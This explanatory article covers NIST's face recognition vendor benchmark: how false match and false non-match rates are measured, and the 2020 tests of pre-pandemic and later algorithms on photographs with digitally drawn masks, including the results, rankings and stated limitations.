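# How government testing programs keep evaluations valid when deployment conditions change suddenly

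## How the US face recognition benchmark worked before masks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, runs a public benchmark of face recognition software, which was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023. Developers anywhere in the world submit their software. NIST runs it on large collections of photographs, many of them from government files, and publishes the error rates on a public website under the developer's name. Police forces, government buyers and vendors use those figures to judge which products work.

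From March 2020, travellers wore masks because of the coronavirus pandemic, and the benchmark's figures no longer applied to many of the faces in front of the cameras. The 25 March 2020 edition of *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) described six sets of test images. Two included faces partly hidden by hair or hands, but none consisted of people in masks. In the same edition, NIST announced that it had closed all four tracks of the benchmark to new submissions "indefinitely" because of the virus. The published tables were still accurate, and a buyer could read there that a good product turned away about three travellers in a thousand, but could not learn how many masked travellers it would turn away.

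### From photograph to decision

Face recognition comes in two forms. One-to-one recognition checks a face against a single claimed identity, as an automatic passport gate does. One-to-many recognition searches a database for a face, as detectives do with a photograph of an unknown suspect. NIST tests both, and it began its work on masks with one-to-one recognition.

A one-to-one check compares a stored photograph (from a passport application, say), called the reference image, with the probe image, which the camera at the gate has just taken. The software converts each image into a template, a block of data holding the features it extracted from the face. NIST does not regulate what goes into a template. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023), the specification that submissions must follow, calls the format "entirely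 proprietary". A second function takes the two templates and returns one number, the similarity score. The system declares a match if the score reaches a set threshold.

Such a system can go wrong in two ways. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that the system wrongly rejects at a given threshold: a traveller holds her own passport and the gate stays shut. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons of two different people that the system wrongly accepts at a given threshold: someone walks through on another person's passport. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, give the formulas as

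FNMR(T) = 1 − (1/N) Σ H(uᵢ − T)

FMR(T) = (1/N) Σ H(vᵢ − T)

Here T is the threshold, the u's are the scores from comparisons of the same person ("genuine" scores), and the v's are the scores from comparisons of different people ("impostor" scores). N is the number of u's or v's, whichever the formula uses. H is a step function that equals 1 when its argument is zero or more and 0 otherwise, so each sum counts the matches, which are the scores at or above the threshold.

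Ten invented scores are enough to see how this works. Suppose five genuine comparisons give 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.62 and 0.48, and five impostor comparisons give 0.55, 0.41, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.10. At a threshold of 0.62, four of the five genuine scores pass, including the one that equals the threshold, so FNMR is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. No impostor passes, so FMR is 0. Other thresholds give other pairs of errors:

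| Threshold | Genuine scores rejected | FNMR | Impostor scores accepted | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | none | 0 | 0.55, 0.41 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | none | 0 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.2 | none | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.77, 0.62, 0.48 | 0.6 | none | 0 |

A higher threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine travellers. No threshold eliminates both errors here, because one impostor (0.55) scores higher than one genuine traveller (0.48).

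An FNMR therefore means little without the corresponding FMR. NIST usually fixes the FMR first and then derives the threshold from the impostor scores. For an FMR of 0.00001, it sets the threshold at the score that only one impostor comparison in 100,000 reaches, and reports the FNMR at that threshold. This also makes products comparable when their scores are on different scales. By a statistical rule of thumb, N independent comparisons cannot support an FMR below about 3/N. An FMR of 0.00001 therefore requires at least 300,000 impostor comparisons, and somewhat more in practice because NIST reuses images. The benchmark made far more than that, on the order of ten billion on visa photographs alone.

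On unmasked border photographs, the most accurate algorithms that Ngan and colleagues examined rejected about 0.3% of genuine travellers (an FNMR of 0.003) while accepting no more than one impostor in 100,000 (an FMR of 0.00001). At the same FMR, a submission from the computer maker Acer rejected about 84% of genuine comparisons, so a buyer needed the figure for a particular product, not for face recognition in general.

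How NIST scores processing failures becomes important once something covers the face. Software sometimes fails to find a face in an image or rejects the image. NIST keeps these cases and gives any comparison with a failed template a low score, so a missed face in a genuine pair normally raises the FNMR just as a poor comparison would.

### What NIST does with a submission

Under the September 2017 rules in *Still Face 1:1 Verification Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2017), any organization worldwide could enter the test free of charge, with either a prototype or a finished product. A developer signs a participation agreement and sends a compiled library, which is machine code that NIST can run but not read as source code. NIST links the library to its own test program and runs it on its own machines. The library may not communicate with anything outside or retain anything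 from one image to the next, so the same input must always give the same output. The 2017 rules allowed about one second of processing for each template and five milliseconds for each comparison. NIST also limits how often a developer may submit.

The work then follows a fixed order of validation, timing, full evaluation, report generation and publication, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). In validation, the developer and NIST run the same software on the same sample images and check that the outputs are identical. This confirms that the software works the same way at NIST as it did for the developer, but does not measure its accuracy. NIST sends back software that is too slow or keeps crashing. For the rest, it publishes results by developer and version number, and it regenerates the comparative report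 whenever another algorithm completes the test.

NIST treats the library as a black box with fixed parameters and does not train or adjust it. The 2017 rules had still set a time limit for a training function, twelve hours on 6,000 images, but the 2019 FAQ prohibited software from adapting to any data that NIST passes to it. Grother and colleagues explained that the tests "seek to mimic operational reality", and that vendors almost always ship their algorithms for customers to use without adapting them to the customer's own photographs. That seems a sound argument for the design. Anyone who had bought a system in 2019 was likewise limited to using software built for unmasked faces on masked ones until the vendor supplied an upgrade.

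Developers do not see the test photographs either. They learn the broad type of each image (visa portrait, mugshot, photograph "in the wild"), and the FAQ points them to public collections of roughly similar pictures, but NIST keeps the images themselves. Test data withheld from developers in this way is usually called sequestered data. A developer with access to the images could fit a product to those particular faces, and the score would then be a poor measure of how well the product handles new ones.

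### Two collections of government photographs

Of the benchmark's image sets, two became the raw material for the mask tests. Both came from US government operations.

The first dataset contains portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, and Ngan and colleagues used 1,019,232 of these portraits. Immigration offices took them during interviews, with dedicated cameras, dedicated lighting and a white background. The applicants face the camera directly, and the images comply well with the international standard for such portraits.

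The second set holds webcam pictures of travellers entering the United States, and the same study used 5,225,633 of them. The travellers cooperate, but the attendant pointing the camera works under time pressure. Heads turn and tilt, bright backgrounds leave faces underexposed, and a camera held too close distorts the features. The faces are also smaller, with an average of 38 pixels between the eyes, compared with 61 in the application portraits.

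NIST used the portraits as reference images and the webcam pictures as probes. This mimics a border check, where a hurried snapshot has to match a careful photograph from an earlier application. Together the two sets cover about a million people, all adults, from more than 100 countries. Ngan and colleagues say the benchmark had used them since 2018, but its change log lists the comparison as new in July 2019.

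Large operational collections are valuable because their images are unstaged and show the bad light and turned heads that border cameras really produce. But they contain only what the cameras had recorded by the time NIST received them, and before 2020 people who cooperated with a face recognition camera almost always had their faces uncovered. Earlier research on covered faces had mostly dealt with people trying to avoid recognition, for instance at crime scenes.

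### From occasional tests to a permanent one

The benchmark grew out of FERET, a 1990s government research program that built a database of faces and used it to run evaluations. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* page, vendor tests followed in 2000, 2002, 2006, 2010 and 2013. The 2013 test ran from July 2012 to the end of 2013. A company whose product was not ready for one round could wait years for the next.

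NIST changed this in February 2017. Under the new arrangement, developers submit algorithms when they are ready and NIST tests them on a first-come, first-served basis, according to *NIST to launch ongoing face recognition vendor test*, from the trade news site Biometric Update. The stated aim was to bring evaluation into line with development schedules. The first report appeared in June 2017 and the sixteenth in March 2020, or roughly one every two months. By 2022, 296 developers had submitted 814 one-to-one algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT?*

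Keeping the benchmark permanently open to submissions let NIST test new software as it appeared. This helped less with new conditions, because vendors supply the algorithms but only NIST supplies the photographs. NIST renewed its image sets from time to time and ranked developers across several sets at once to reward broad accuracy. Those sets covered poor light, odd angles and more than a decade of ageing, all conditions NIST already had pictures of.

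In 2023 NIST split the program in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers identification and verification, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers tasks such as judging image quality and estimating age. The procedures for taking part did not change (NIST, *Face Technology Evaluations*). New one-to-one results came out in September 2026 (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*). A month later, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that newcomers to the one-to-many test must now first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one recognition.

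### Who relies on the results

Patrick Grother, the NIST scientist who leads the testing, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that vendors "generally have no idea how effective their algorithms are" relative to a competitor's. He was commenting on NIST's one-to-many report of November 2018, which found that 0.2% of searches failed, down from 4% in 2014. Yitu, a Chinese firm near the top of that test, called NIST's testing a global gold standard, as did Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who otherwise criticized NIST's approach. Microsoft wanted a law requiring companies to open their products to independent testing. But participation in NIST's tests was voluntary, and Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM did not take part.

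Buyers rely on the results even more heavily. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?* calls a NIST evaluation "table stakes" for many public and private contracts, and some contracts require one. The Code of Virginia barred the state's purchasing division from approving any face recognition technology that NIST had not evaluated in the FRVT. It also required at least 98 percent true positives on one or more data sets "relevant to the application". A 2025 purchasing directive from the state's Department of General Services repeated the rule.

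In its annual report, the Virginia State Police (2024) cites NIST's periodic testing under quality assurance and links to the one-to-one results. The same passage says that the vendor's algorithms update automatically during routine maintenance. NIST's figures apply to one numbered version of a software library, so a police force whose software updates this way has to check that NIST tested the version it runs, even if the faces don't change.

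### When a correct result stops applying

Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion people draw from it about performance in use, so the same result can be more valid for some conclusions than for others. An FNMR of 0.003 on the border photographs is strong evidence about travellers who stand bare-faced before a similar webcam, but weak evidence about a ceiling camera in a shop, where nobody poses. The Virginia statute's phrase about relevant data sets is an attempt to deal with this problem.

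People had questioned the benchmark's validity before the pandemic. Buolamwini objected that accuracy over a whole population does not show how well a product works for particular demographic groups, and in December 2019 NIST published a separate report on demographic differences. Some observers also thought the tests resembled a laboratory more than real use. Both gaps existed from the start, and a careful buyer could have allowed for them when reading the tables.

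Masks created a gap between the images in NIST's test and those that systems had to process in use, which had not been there when NIST published the results. This is an example of distribution shift, a change in a system's inputs that leaves them unlike those it was built or tested on. A system may perform worse on inputs that differ from those the developer built it on, or it may cope. If the new inputs also differ from those in the test, nobody can tell from the published score which has happened.

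The ten invented scores show how much a change in conditions can raise error rates while the system stays the same. Suppose that some face covering lowers every genuine score by 0.2 and leaves the impostor scores alone. The genuine scores become 0.71, 0.64, 0.57, 0.42 and 0.28. Most installed systems keep a fixed threshold, and at 0.62 the gate now rejects three genuine travellers in five instead of one. The FMR is still 0, so an operator who watched only for impostors would not notice the change. Lowering the threshold to 0.42 would bring the FNMR back to 0.2, but it would also let in the impostor who scored 0.55. Whether real masks affected real scores in this way had to be measured, and NIST published its first figures in July 2020.

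The benchmark has also had measurement errors, which are a different problem. Until January 2019, NIST used a set of mugshots with errors in the identity labels. When photographs of two different people are labeled as the same person, the test treats them as a genuine pair. A good algorithm correctly gives the pair a low score, but the result is counted as a false non-match. If one genuine pair in a hundred were mislabeled this way, even a perfect algorithm would show an FNMR of about 0.01. NIST replaced the set, and Grother and colleagues noted that error rates on the new one were substantially lower than in all earlier reports. They also corrected a software bug that had made some algorithms look slower than they were.

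In those cases the numbers were wrong when they were published. NIST could find the fault by inspecting its own data and code, then correct the data and run the test again. The border figures of early 2020 had no such fault. Running the same test again in April would have produced the same 0.003, which would still have been accurate for bare faces. No check within the test could have revealed that people had started wearing masks. Someone had to notice that at the border or on the street, and the repair required photographs of people in masks, which NIST had not collected.

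## The first mask test, July 2020

NIST had no photographs of travellers in masks, so it drew masks onto the photographs it had. Ngan and colleagues ran 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic on the border webcam photographs, first unaltered and then with a mask drawn over each face. They published the results on 27 July 2020 as NIST report 8311, Part 6A, which also supplied the error rates for bare faces at the border.

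### How the software drew a mask

To draw the masks, NIST first used Dlib, an open-source software toolkit, to search each webcam picture for a face. When Dlib found one, it placed 68 landmarks, which are points that trace features such as the jaw, nose and eyes. NIST's program then used some of these landmarks to outline the mask. For a wide mask, which spans the full width of the face, it joined them into a polygon and added two points between each neighboring pair to smooth the edge. For a round mask, closer in shape to an N95 respirator, it used them to draw an ellipse. It then filled the shape with one flat color, usually black or roughly the light blue of a surgical mask.

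The choice of landmarks also determined how high the mask reached. At low coverage the mask sat below the nose, at medium coverage it covered the nose as masks typically do, and at high coverage it came close to the eyes and hid around 70% of the face. NIST measured error rates for light-blue masks in both shapes and black masks in the wide shape, each at all three heights, which made nine variants. It also drew round black masks and white masks, but for those it reported only how often algorithms failed to produce a template.

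When Dlib did not find a face in a picture, the program positioned the mask from the coordinates of the eyes, using the standard proportions of a passport-style portrait. Those coordinates came from good face recognition algorithms in the benchmark itself, according to the conference slides *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020). This let NIST put a mask on all 5.2 million webcam pictures. Dropping the pictures in which Dlib found no face would probably have removed many dark or badly turned faces and made the test easier than face recognition at a real border.

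The application portraits, which served as reference images, remained unmasked. Likewise, a masked traveller in the summer of 2020 had an unmasked passport or visa photograph on file, usually taken before the pandemic.

### Why NIST did not photograph people in masks

Ngan and colleagues say they lacked the time and resources to collect new photographs. Drawing masks digitally let NIST use the large collections it already held, without volunteers or cameras. Privacy International's *NIST develops dataset of synthetically masked faces to test facial recognition algorithms* reported the same reason while the study was still being planned.

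Drawing the masks also let NIST isolate their effect. Real photographs of the same traveller with and without a mask differ in light, pose and expression as well, but NIST's pairs differed only in the mask, so any change in an algorithm's error rate had to come from the mask. NIST could also vary the mask's color or height alone, and test every developer's software on identical images. Speaking of the benchmark as a whole, Patrick Grother told AFCEA, an association for defense communications and electronics, that large runs on hidden images bring "repeatability and fairness and statistical robustness".

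Dataset size mattered most for measuring false matches, the rarer of the two errors. Suppose NIST had recruited 500 volunteers and photographed each of them once with a mask and once without. Comparing each masked photograph with everyone else's unmasked photograph would give 500 × 499 = 249,500 impostor comparisons, fewer than the 300,000 that the rule of thumb requires for an FMR of 0.00001. The 500 genuine comparisons would be even less useful, because an FNMR of 0.003 would produce only one or two rejections on average.

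The border photographs allowed far more comparisons. The follow-up report, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), lists 3,225,633 genuine comparisons, covering 535,329 people, and 200 million impostor comparisons for this data. With this many comparisons, chance can hardly change an algorithm's FNMR by more than a fraction of a percentage point. The serious doubt about the figures is whether a drawn mask affects recognition the way a real one does.

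### One threshold for bare and masked faces

For each algorithm, NIST used unmasked photographs to set the threshold at the score that gave a false match rate (FMR) of 0.00001, or about 2,000 false matches in 200 million impostor comparisons. It then ran the masked photographs at the same threshold.

NIST kept the threshold it had set for unmasked faces, because an operator whose gates had worked well in February would have had no obvious reason to change the setting before masks arrived. The masked false non-match rate (FNMR) in the report is therefore the rejection rate that an operator would see after changing nothing. Masks could also change the false match rate at a fixed threshold, so Ngan and colleagues report both error rates.

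NIST did not have time to run every algorithm on every mask variant. Only the wide, light-blue mask at medium coverage has results for all 89 algorithms, so it is the fairest basis for comparing products.

### How many travellers the algorithms rejected

Every submission rejected more genuine travellers once the masks were on, except three that had already rejected all of them without masks. The lowest error rates rose from about 0.3% on bare faces to about 5% under the high-coverage mask. Ngan and colleagues called the 5% noteworthy, given how little of the face remained visible.

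NIST's press release said that even the best of the 89 algorithms had error rates between 5% and 50%. This slightly overstated the errors of the most accurate algorithms, because the 5% figure is for the largest mask. With the mask at its typical height, the top two rejected 2.4% and 2.8% of genuine travellers. The report's tables do support the upper end of the range. Without masks, 38 algorithms rejected fewer than 1% of genuine travellers, a respectable result by the standards of early 2020. With the wide, medium, light-blue mask, 19 of those 38 rejected more than 20%, and one of them rejected slightly more than half.

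Two algorithms from established companies show how widely the results varied: deepglint-002, from the Chinese company DeepGlint, and idemia-005, from the French company Idemia. The table uses their error rates to estimate how many of 100,000 travellers, all carrying their own documents, each algorithm would wrongly reject.

| Mask on the traveller | Rejected by deepglint-002 | Rejected by idemia-005 |
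|---|---|---|
| None | 390 | 1,110 |
| Wide, light blue, low coverage | 770 | 20,510 |
| Wide, light blue, medium coverage | 2,370 | 64,690 |
| Wide, light blue, high coverage | 4,550 | 69,680 |
| Round, light blue, medium coverage | 1,410 | 43,870 |
| Wide, black, medium coverage | 2,540 | 74,020 |

Without masks, the two algorithms differ by 720 travellers in 100,000, and a border agency might reasonably have chosen between them on price. With an ordinary surgical-style mask, the difference is 62,320. An airport using deepglint-002 would have needed more staff to handle the people its gates turned away, while at one using idemia-005 the automatic gates would have been practically useless. (The October slides give Idemia's rate under the wide mask as 43%, but the tables in both NIST reports give 64.7% for that mask and 43.9% for the round one.) Idemia submitted a successor that was far more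 tolerant of masks in July 2020, too late for this test.

The usual remedy for a false rejection is to try again, which works when the traveller can correct something, such as by facing the camera or moving out of a shadow. Ngan and colleagues warned that a second attempt may not work with masks, because the same algorithm is likely to fail on the same covered face. Even if the two attempts were independent, idemia-005 would reject about 42% of travellers twice (0.647 × 0.647).

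These rejections include template failures as well as low scores, and NIST counted the failures separately on 10,000 images of each kind of mask. Under the wide, medium, light-blue mask, idemia-005 failed to produce a template for only 0.7% of the images, so nearly all of its rejections came from low scores. An algorithm from the Korean security company S1 failed to produce one for 93%, which accounts for almost all of its 94.6% FNMR. To reduce these rejections, S1 would have had to start with face detection, and Idemia with the comparison of partly hidden faces. NIST's count misses some detection errors, though, because software that mistakes another part of the picture for a face still produces a template.

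### Height, shape and color

For the median algorithm, masks multiplied the FNMR by around 10 at low coverage, 25 at medium and 36 at high. The last multiplier covers only the 21 algorithms that NIST ran on the high-coverage light-blue mask, most of which were among the more accurate. Among algorithms with results for both heights, the wide mask produced a median of 5.7 times as many false rejections at high coverage as at low.

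NIST tested masks worn below the nose, though few people wear them that way, because staff at some gates could ask a traveller to pull the mask down for a moment. At an airport using idemia-005, that request would have cut rejections from about 65% to about 21%, which is still far too many. World Privacy Forum's *Face Recognition and Face Masks* (2020), a brief published three days after the report, argued that nobody should have to risk their health by taking off a mask for a face recognition system.

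Wide masks produced roughly twice as many false rejections as round ones, which generally cover less of the face. Most algorithms also did worse with black masks than with light-blue ones, and Ngan and colleagues said they did not know why. Template failures explain part of the difference for some products. For Kneron's kneron-005, these rose from 17% of images with the wide, medium, light-blue mask to 44% with the black one. Dahua's algorithm, however, did better with black masks, rejecting 11.9% of travellers compared with 17.8% in light blue.

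### Impostors gained nothing

Masks on the probe image alone did not make it easier to pass as someone else, as they could have if software had begun to treat covered faces as alike. In most cases the FMR fell, usually by less than a factor of two, so an algorithm set to accept one impostor in 100,000 accepted somewhat fewer. In the previous section's example of ten invented scores, impostors' scores did not change, and the measured effect was close to that.

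This part of the report was reassuring for a border agency. Using an old algorithm at its old threshold would cause queues, but it would not make it easier for masked impostors to get through. The two error rates are easy to confuse. The World Privacy Forum brief reported higher false match rates for black masks and larger masks, but the increases were in false non-match rates. That mistake could lead readers to fear a security failure, when NIST had found a very large inconvenience.

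### A good rank on bare faces was an unreliable guide

Among the 38 algorithms with an unmasked FNMR below 1%, the wide, medium, light-blue mask multiplied FNMR by anywhere from about 3 to more than 80. Buyers therefore couldn't scale up all the published figures by the same amount, and the best product without masks might not be the best with them.

The old ranking still had some value at the top, since eight of the ten best algorithms on bare faces were also among the ten best on masked ones. Further down, and for one or two leaders, it could badly mislead a buyer. The next table again shows wrongly rejected travellers per 100,000, with each algorithm's rank among the 89 in brackets. "Masked" means the wide, medium, light-blue mask.

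| Algorithm | Unmasked (rank) | Masked (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| ntechlab-008 | 330 (1) | 6,420 (7) |
| dahua-004 | 380 (4) | 17,840 (18) |
| deepglint-002 | 390 (5) | 2,370 (1) |
| cyberlink-004 | 610 (21) | 21,150 (21) |
| tevian-005 | 610 (22) | 50,440 (56) |
| paravision-004 | 880 (31) | 2,810 (2) |
| intsysmsu-002 | 890 (32) | 31,380 (38) |
| cib-000 | 2,490 (63) | 16,700 (16) |

CyberLink's and Tevian's algorithms had the same error rate on bare faces to four decimal places, but Tevian's rejected more than twice as many people when they wore masks. Paravision's algorithm and Lomonosov Moscow State University's (intsysmsu-002) ranked next to each other on bare faces, but their error rates differed by a factor of eleven on masked ones. A buyer who chose Dahua's algorithm over Paravision's in February 2020 because it made fewer than half as many errors would have had more than six times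 as many by summer, when people were wearing masks. An algorithm from a Canon subsidiary in Beijing (cib-000) ranked 63rd on bare faces but beat Dahua's on masked ones.

The report does not explain why some algorithms coped, and the reason would be hard to tell from the compiled libraries that developers send to NIST. Perhaps some developers had trained their software on faces partly covered by scarves, hands or sunglasses, or the software relied more on the region around the eyes. The scores on unmasked faces did not reflect whatever made the difference. Under the heading "Know Your Algorithm", Ngan and colleagues concluded that because an installation usually runs a single algorithm, its owner has to find out how that one behaves, preferably by measuring it on the site's own images of people in actual masks.

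### Nobody could have prepared

NIST told developers beforehand that it would run their existing algorithms on masked images, and it invited them to submit software designed to handle masks for the next round. Biometric Update discussed the plan with Grother in April 2020. This advance notice could not affect the July results because NIST already had the algorithms, which developers had finished when NIST was testing only unmasked faces.

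In effect, NIST tested a large part of the industry without notice. Airports and police forces in the summer of 2020 were running software from 2019, so they needed the error rates of products whose developers had made no special effort to handle masks. Testing frozen submissions approximated those rates, though the benchmark also accepts prototypes and a customer may have had an older or newer version than the one at NIST. If NIST had invited new submissions first, the error rates would have shown how well developers could handle masks after some months of work.

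The early cut-off also makes the good results more informative. DeepGlint submitted its algorithm on 15 November 2019 and Paravision on 11 December 2019, before anyone was planning for a pandemic. The algorithms' tolerance of masks must have been a by-product of how the companies built their software in general. If the same scores had come from software submitted in July, nobody could have known whether they reflected general robustness or a few weeks of training on blue polygons drawn to represent masks.

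NIST's "mid-March" cut-off was approximate. Two of the 89 algorithms are dated 18 March 2020, and one of them, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, came fifth under the wide, medium, light-blue mask. Masks were already common in East Asia by then, and a developer there might have been working on masked faces for its own customers. Ngan and colleagues nevertheless classed all 89 as pre-pandemic, reasoning that no developer expected NIST to test on masks. That rules out preparation for this test, but the developers of the last few submissions might still have prepared for masks in general.

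A permanent benchmark therefore lets testers run stored algorithms under conditions that nobody foresaw when the algorithms were submitted. Each one is a sample of what the industry could do on the day of submission. The supply of such algorithms shrinks over time, however. NIST left out algorithms that had expired before June 2020, and every submission after the announcement came from a developer who knew that masks would be in the test.

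### The limits that NIST stated

Ngan and colleagues wrote that, as a simulation, the study "likely doesn't fully capture the effects of masks on face recognition". Their first concern was fit, because the software shaped each mask to the landmarks of the individual face, whereas real masks come in a few sizes and gap, slip and crease. The drawn masks also had no texture, straps or folds.

The test also missed the effects of masks on cameras, because the masks were drawn onto photographs of bare faces. Many cameras adjust their exposure to the light they receive. A black mask reflects little light, so the camera may overexpose the skin around the eyes, the only part of the face still available for recognition. A white mask may have the opposite effect. Some cameras also detect a face before they focus or shoot, and may fail to detect a masked one. These effects would probably make people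 in real masks harder to recognize than people in drawn ones. The direction of the error from fit is less predictable, because a loose mask may show more of the face or less.

All the masks had a single flat color. By July people were wearing masks with logos, slogans and patterns, some sold as a way to thwart face recognition. Ngan and colleagues thought a pattern might cause software to misjudge where the face was. Someone had also suggested to them that a person who always wears the same patterned mask would be easier to identify. They did not want to encourage developers to identify people by their masks, because mass-produced masks might make different people look more alike.

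The study did not cover several common uses of face recognition. NIST ran no one-to-many searches, so the results gave police forces searching a database only a first indication of what to expect. It did not add goggles or glasses to the faces or mask the reference images. The people in the photographs were cooperating and mostly looking at the camera, unlike passers-by under a surveillance camera. The study also left out the staff who step in when the machine fails. At a border, an officer usually examines travellers whom the gate rejects, so the 64,690 rejections measure the officers' workload more than the number of people refused entry.

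NIST postponed its breakdown of results by demographic group until developers had submitted algorithms that handled masks better. The delay is understandable, but it meant that a report intended for immediate use could not show whether masks widened or narrowed the demographic differences NIST had reported in December 2019.

Researchers outside NIST both used its method and questioned it. *Masked Face Recognition* (2021) drew blue masks using NIST's method and examined whether simulated masks can stand in for real ones. *Self-restrained Triplet Loss for Accurate Masked Face Recognition* (2021) objected that drawn masks may not reflect the effect of wearing a real one. NIST researchers were also interested in checking their results against images that the Department of Homeland Security had collected from volunteers in real masks, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS-MdTF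 event focuses on facial recognition of mask-wearing pandemic travelers*.

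## The second mask test and the delay before results

Ngan and colleagues published their second mask report, NIST report 8331, on 30 November 2020. The July report had covered software whose developers did not expect masks in the test. For the second, they added 65 algorithms submitted to NIST since mid-March and listed them with the older ones, for a total of 152. The report's list, however, dates 66 algorithms to the later period, and the medians below cover all 66. Ngan and colleagues used the same 6.2 million photographs and, as before, drew the masks digitally and set each threshold on unmasked faces.

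The second test added red and white masks, and in some comparisons both the stored photograph and the one from the gate had a mask. These masked pairs exposed a security problem that the July test could not have found.

### Gains in the middle of the field, none at the top

The best-known figure from the report is a fall of about 25% in the median false non-match rate (FNMR). It seems to come from the ratio of each algorithm's masked FNMR to its unmasked one, which had a median of 27.7 for the older group and 20.6 for the newer, a 26% drop. The rejection rates themselves fell by a similar proportion. With a wide, light-blue mask at medium coverage, the median older algorithm rejected about 40% of genuine travellers and the median newer one about 28%, which is still too many for an unattended gate.

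In the best cases, the false non-match rate (FNMR) rose from 0.3–0.5% on bare faces to 2.4–5% on masked ones. Ngan and colleagues said this was similar to the best results on bare faces in mid-2017. At a conference in October, they had estimated the setback at two to three years.

The lowest masked error rate had not improved since July. DeepGlint's and Paravision's algorithms from late 2019 still ranked first and second, at 2.4% and 2.8%, and neither company has a newer algorithm in the tables. The best new algorithm, submitted on 25 September by the Chinese company XForward AI, reached 2.9%. Seven of the ten best algorithms were new, but some new algorithms with an unmasked FNMR below 1% still rejected between 10% and 40% of masked travellers.

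Some algorithms did much worse with red masks than their light-blue results would have suggested. CyberLink's new algorithm rejected about 13% of travellers in white masks, 14% in light blue and 16% in black, but 43% in red. Template failures account for only about four of the 29 percentage points between light blue and red. An algorithm from Pensees, a Singapore company, rejected 4.6% in light blue and 13.4% in red, while DeepGlint's stayed between 2.3% and 2.5% in all four colors. NIST did not investigate the cause of these differences.

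### Did developers adapt to masks?

The trade publication Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report* presented the 25% drop in error rates as the effect of developers training specifically for masks. But Ngan and colleagues did not know which algorithms had been built with masks in mind, and wrote only that "a number of developers" had evidently adapted.

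The 25% is poor evidence on this point in either direction, because the two groups contain different companies. Of the 66 newer algorithms, 32 came from developers who also had a pre-pandemic algorithm in the tables. The other 34 came from newcomers, or from companies whose older software was no longer listed. Splitting the newer group this way changes the picture:

| Group | Median share of masked travellers rejected |
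|---|---|
| 32 returning developers, older algorithm | 42% |
| The same 32 developers, newer algorithm | 17% |
| The other 34 newer algorithms | 39% |

Returning developers had cut their masked error rate by more than half, but many weak entries from other developers hid most of the gain.

That still doesn't prove the developers worked on masks. Face recognition was improving anyway, and some of the older algorithms dated from June 2019. A fairer test is whether a developer's masked results improved by more than its unmasked ones. Eight of the 32 developers have to be left out because their older algorithms rejected more than 3% of bare faces, and two of those rejected every face. Fixing faults that serious would improve results with or without masks. Among the remaining 24, the median drop in errors was about 30% for bare faces and about 54% for masked faces. For 19 of the 24, the masked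 error rate changed by a more favorable factor than the unmasked rate. The 19 include one company, Sertis, whose error rates rose on both.

The table gives wrongly rejected travellers per 100,000 for nine of them, before and after. "Masked" again means the wide, light-blue mask at medium coverage.

| Developer | Bare, before | Bare, after | Masked, before | Masked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1,110 | 480 | 64,690 | 5,390 |
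| Fujitsu | 1,800 | 780 | 50,520 | 4,270 |
| Tevian | 610 | 380 | 50,440 | 5,470 |
| iQIYI | 1,280 | 860 | 28,670 | 4,450 |
| Dahua | 380 | 340 | 17,840 | 6,600 |
| VisionLabs | 340 | 280 | 5,790 | 3,550 |
| Neurotechnology | 1,000 | 510 | 34,500 | 17,680 |
| Canon (Beijing) | 2,490 | 360 | 16,700 | 7,310 |
| Tech5 | 450 | 370 | 8,390 | 9,410 |

Idemia and Fujitsu cut their masked errors about twelvefold and Tevian about ninefold, while their unmasked errors roughly halved. These are the report's "factor of 10" gains, and general progress probably doesn't explain them. Dahua's case is almost as clear, since its accuracy on bare faces barely changed. Neurotechnology's errors halved on both kinds of image, as you would expect from general progress. Tech5 got better without masks and slightly worse with them. Rank One, an American company with two algorithms in the newer group, did worse still.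 Its November submission matched its June one on bare faces but rejected 55% of masked travellers, up from 35%.

The conclusion is uncertain for a few reasons. An algorithm that already rejects only 0.3% of bare faces has little room to improve on them, so the same general progress might show up mainly on the harder masked images. Developers who returned within eight months may also have been the ones with a mask product to show. Biometric Update's *NIST face biometrics accuracy update shows same top vendors for people wearing masks* reports that NIST had also raised the time allowed for extracting features from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds, so that algorithms could handle both kinds of face. Some of the newer software may have improved simply because it had more time. None of this seems enough to explain a twelvefold gain. Adaptation is plausible for the companies in the middle of the 24, whose masked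 errors fell by half, but the tables are not enough to establish it.

### When both photographs show a mask

Masks had not helped impostors in the July test, but the stored photographs in that test always showed unmasked faces. An airport can also photograph passengers at check-in and compare that picture with new ones taken at later checkpoints. In 2020, passengers would have been wearing masks in both.

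With both faces masked, many algorithms rejected fewer genuine travellers than with one masked. The false match rate (FMR), however, rose steeply. For most algorithms it was 10 to 100 times higher at the same threshold. NIST had set that threshold to let through one impostor in 100,000:

| Photographs compared | Impostors accepted per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Both bare | 1 |
| One masked | usually between 0.5 and 1 |
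| Both masked, most algorithms | 10 to 100 |
| Both masked, Idemia and Pensees | about 1 |

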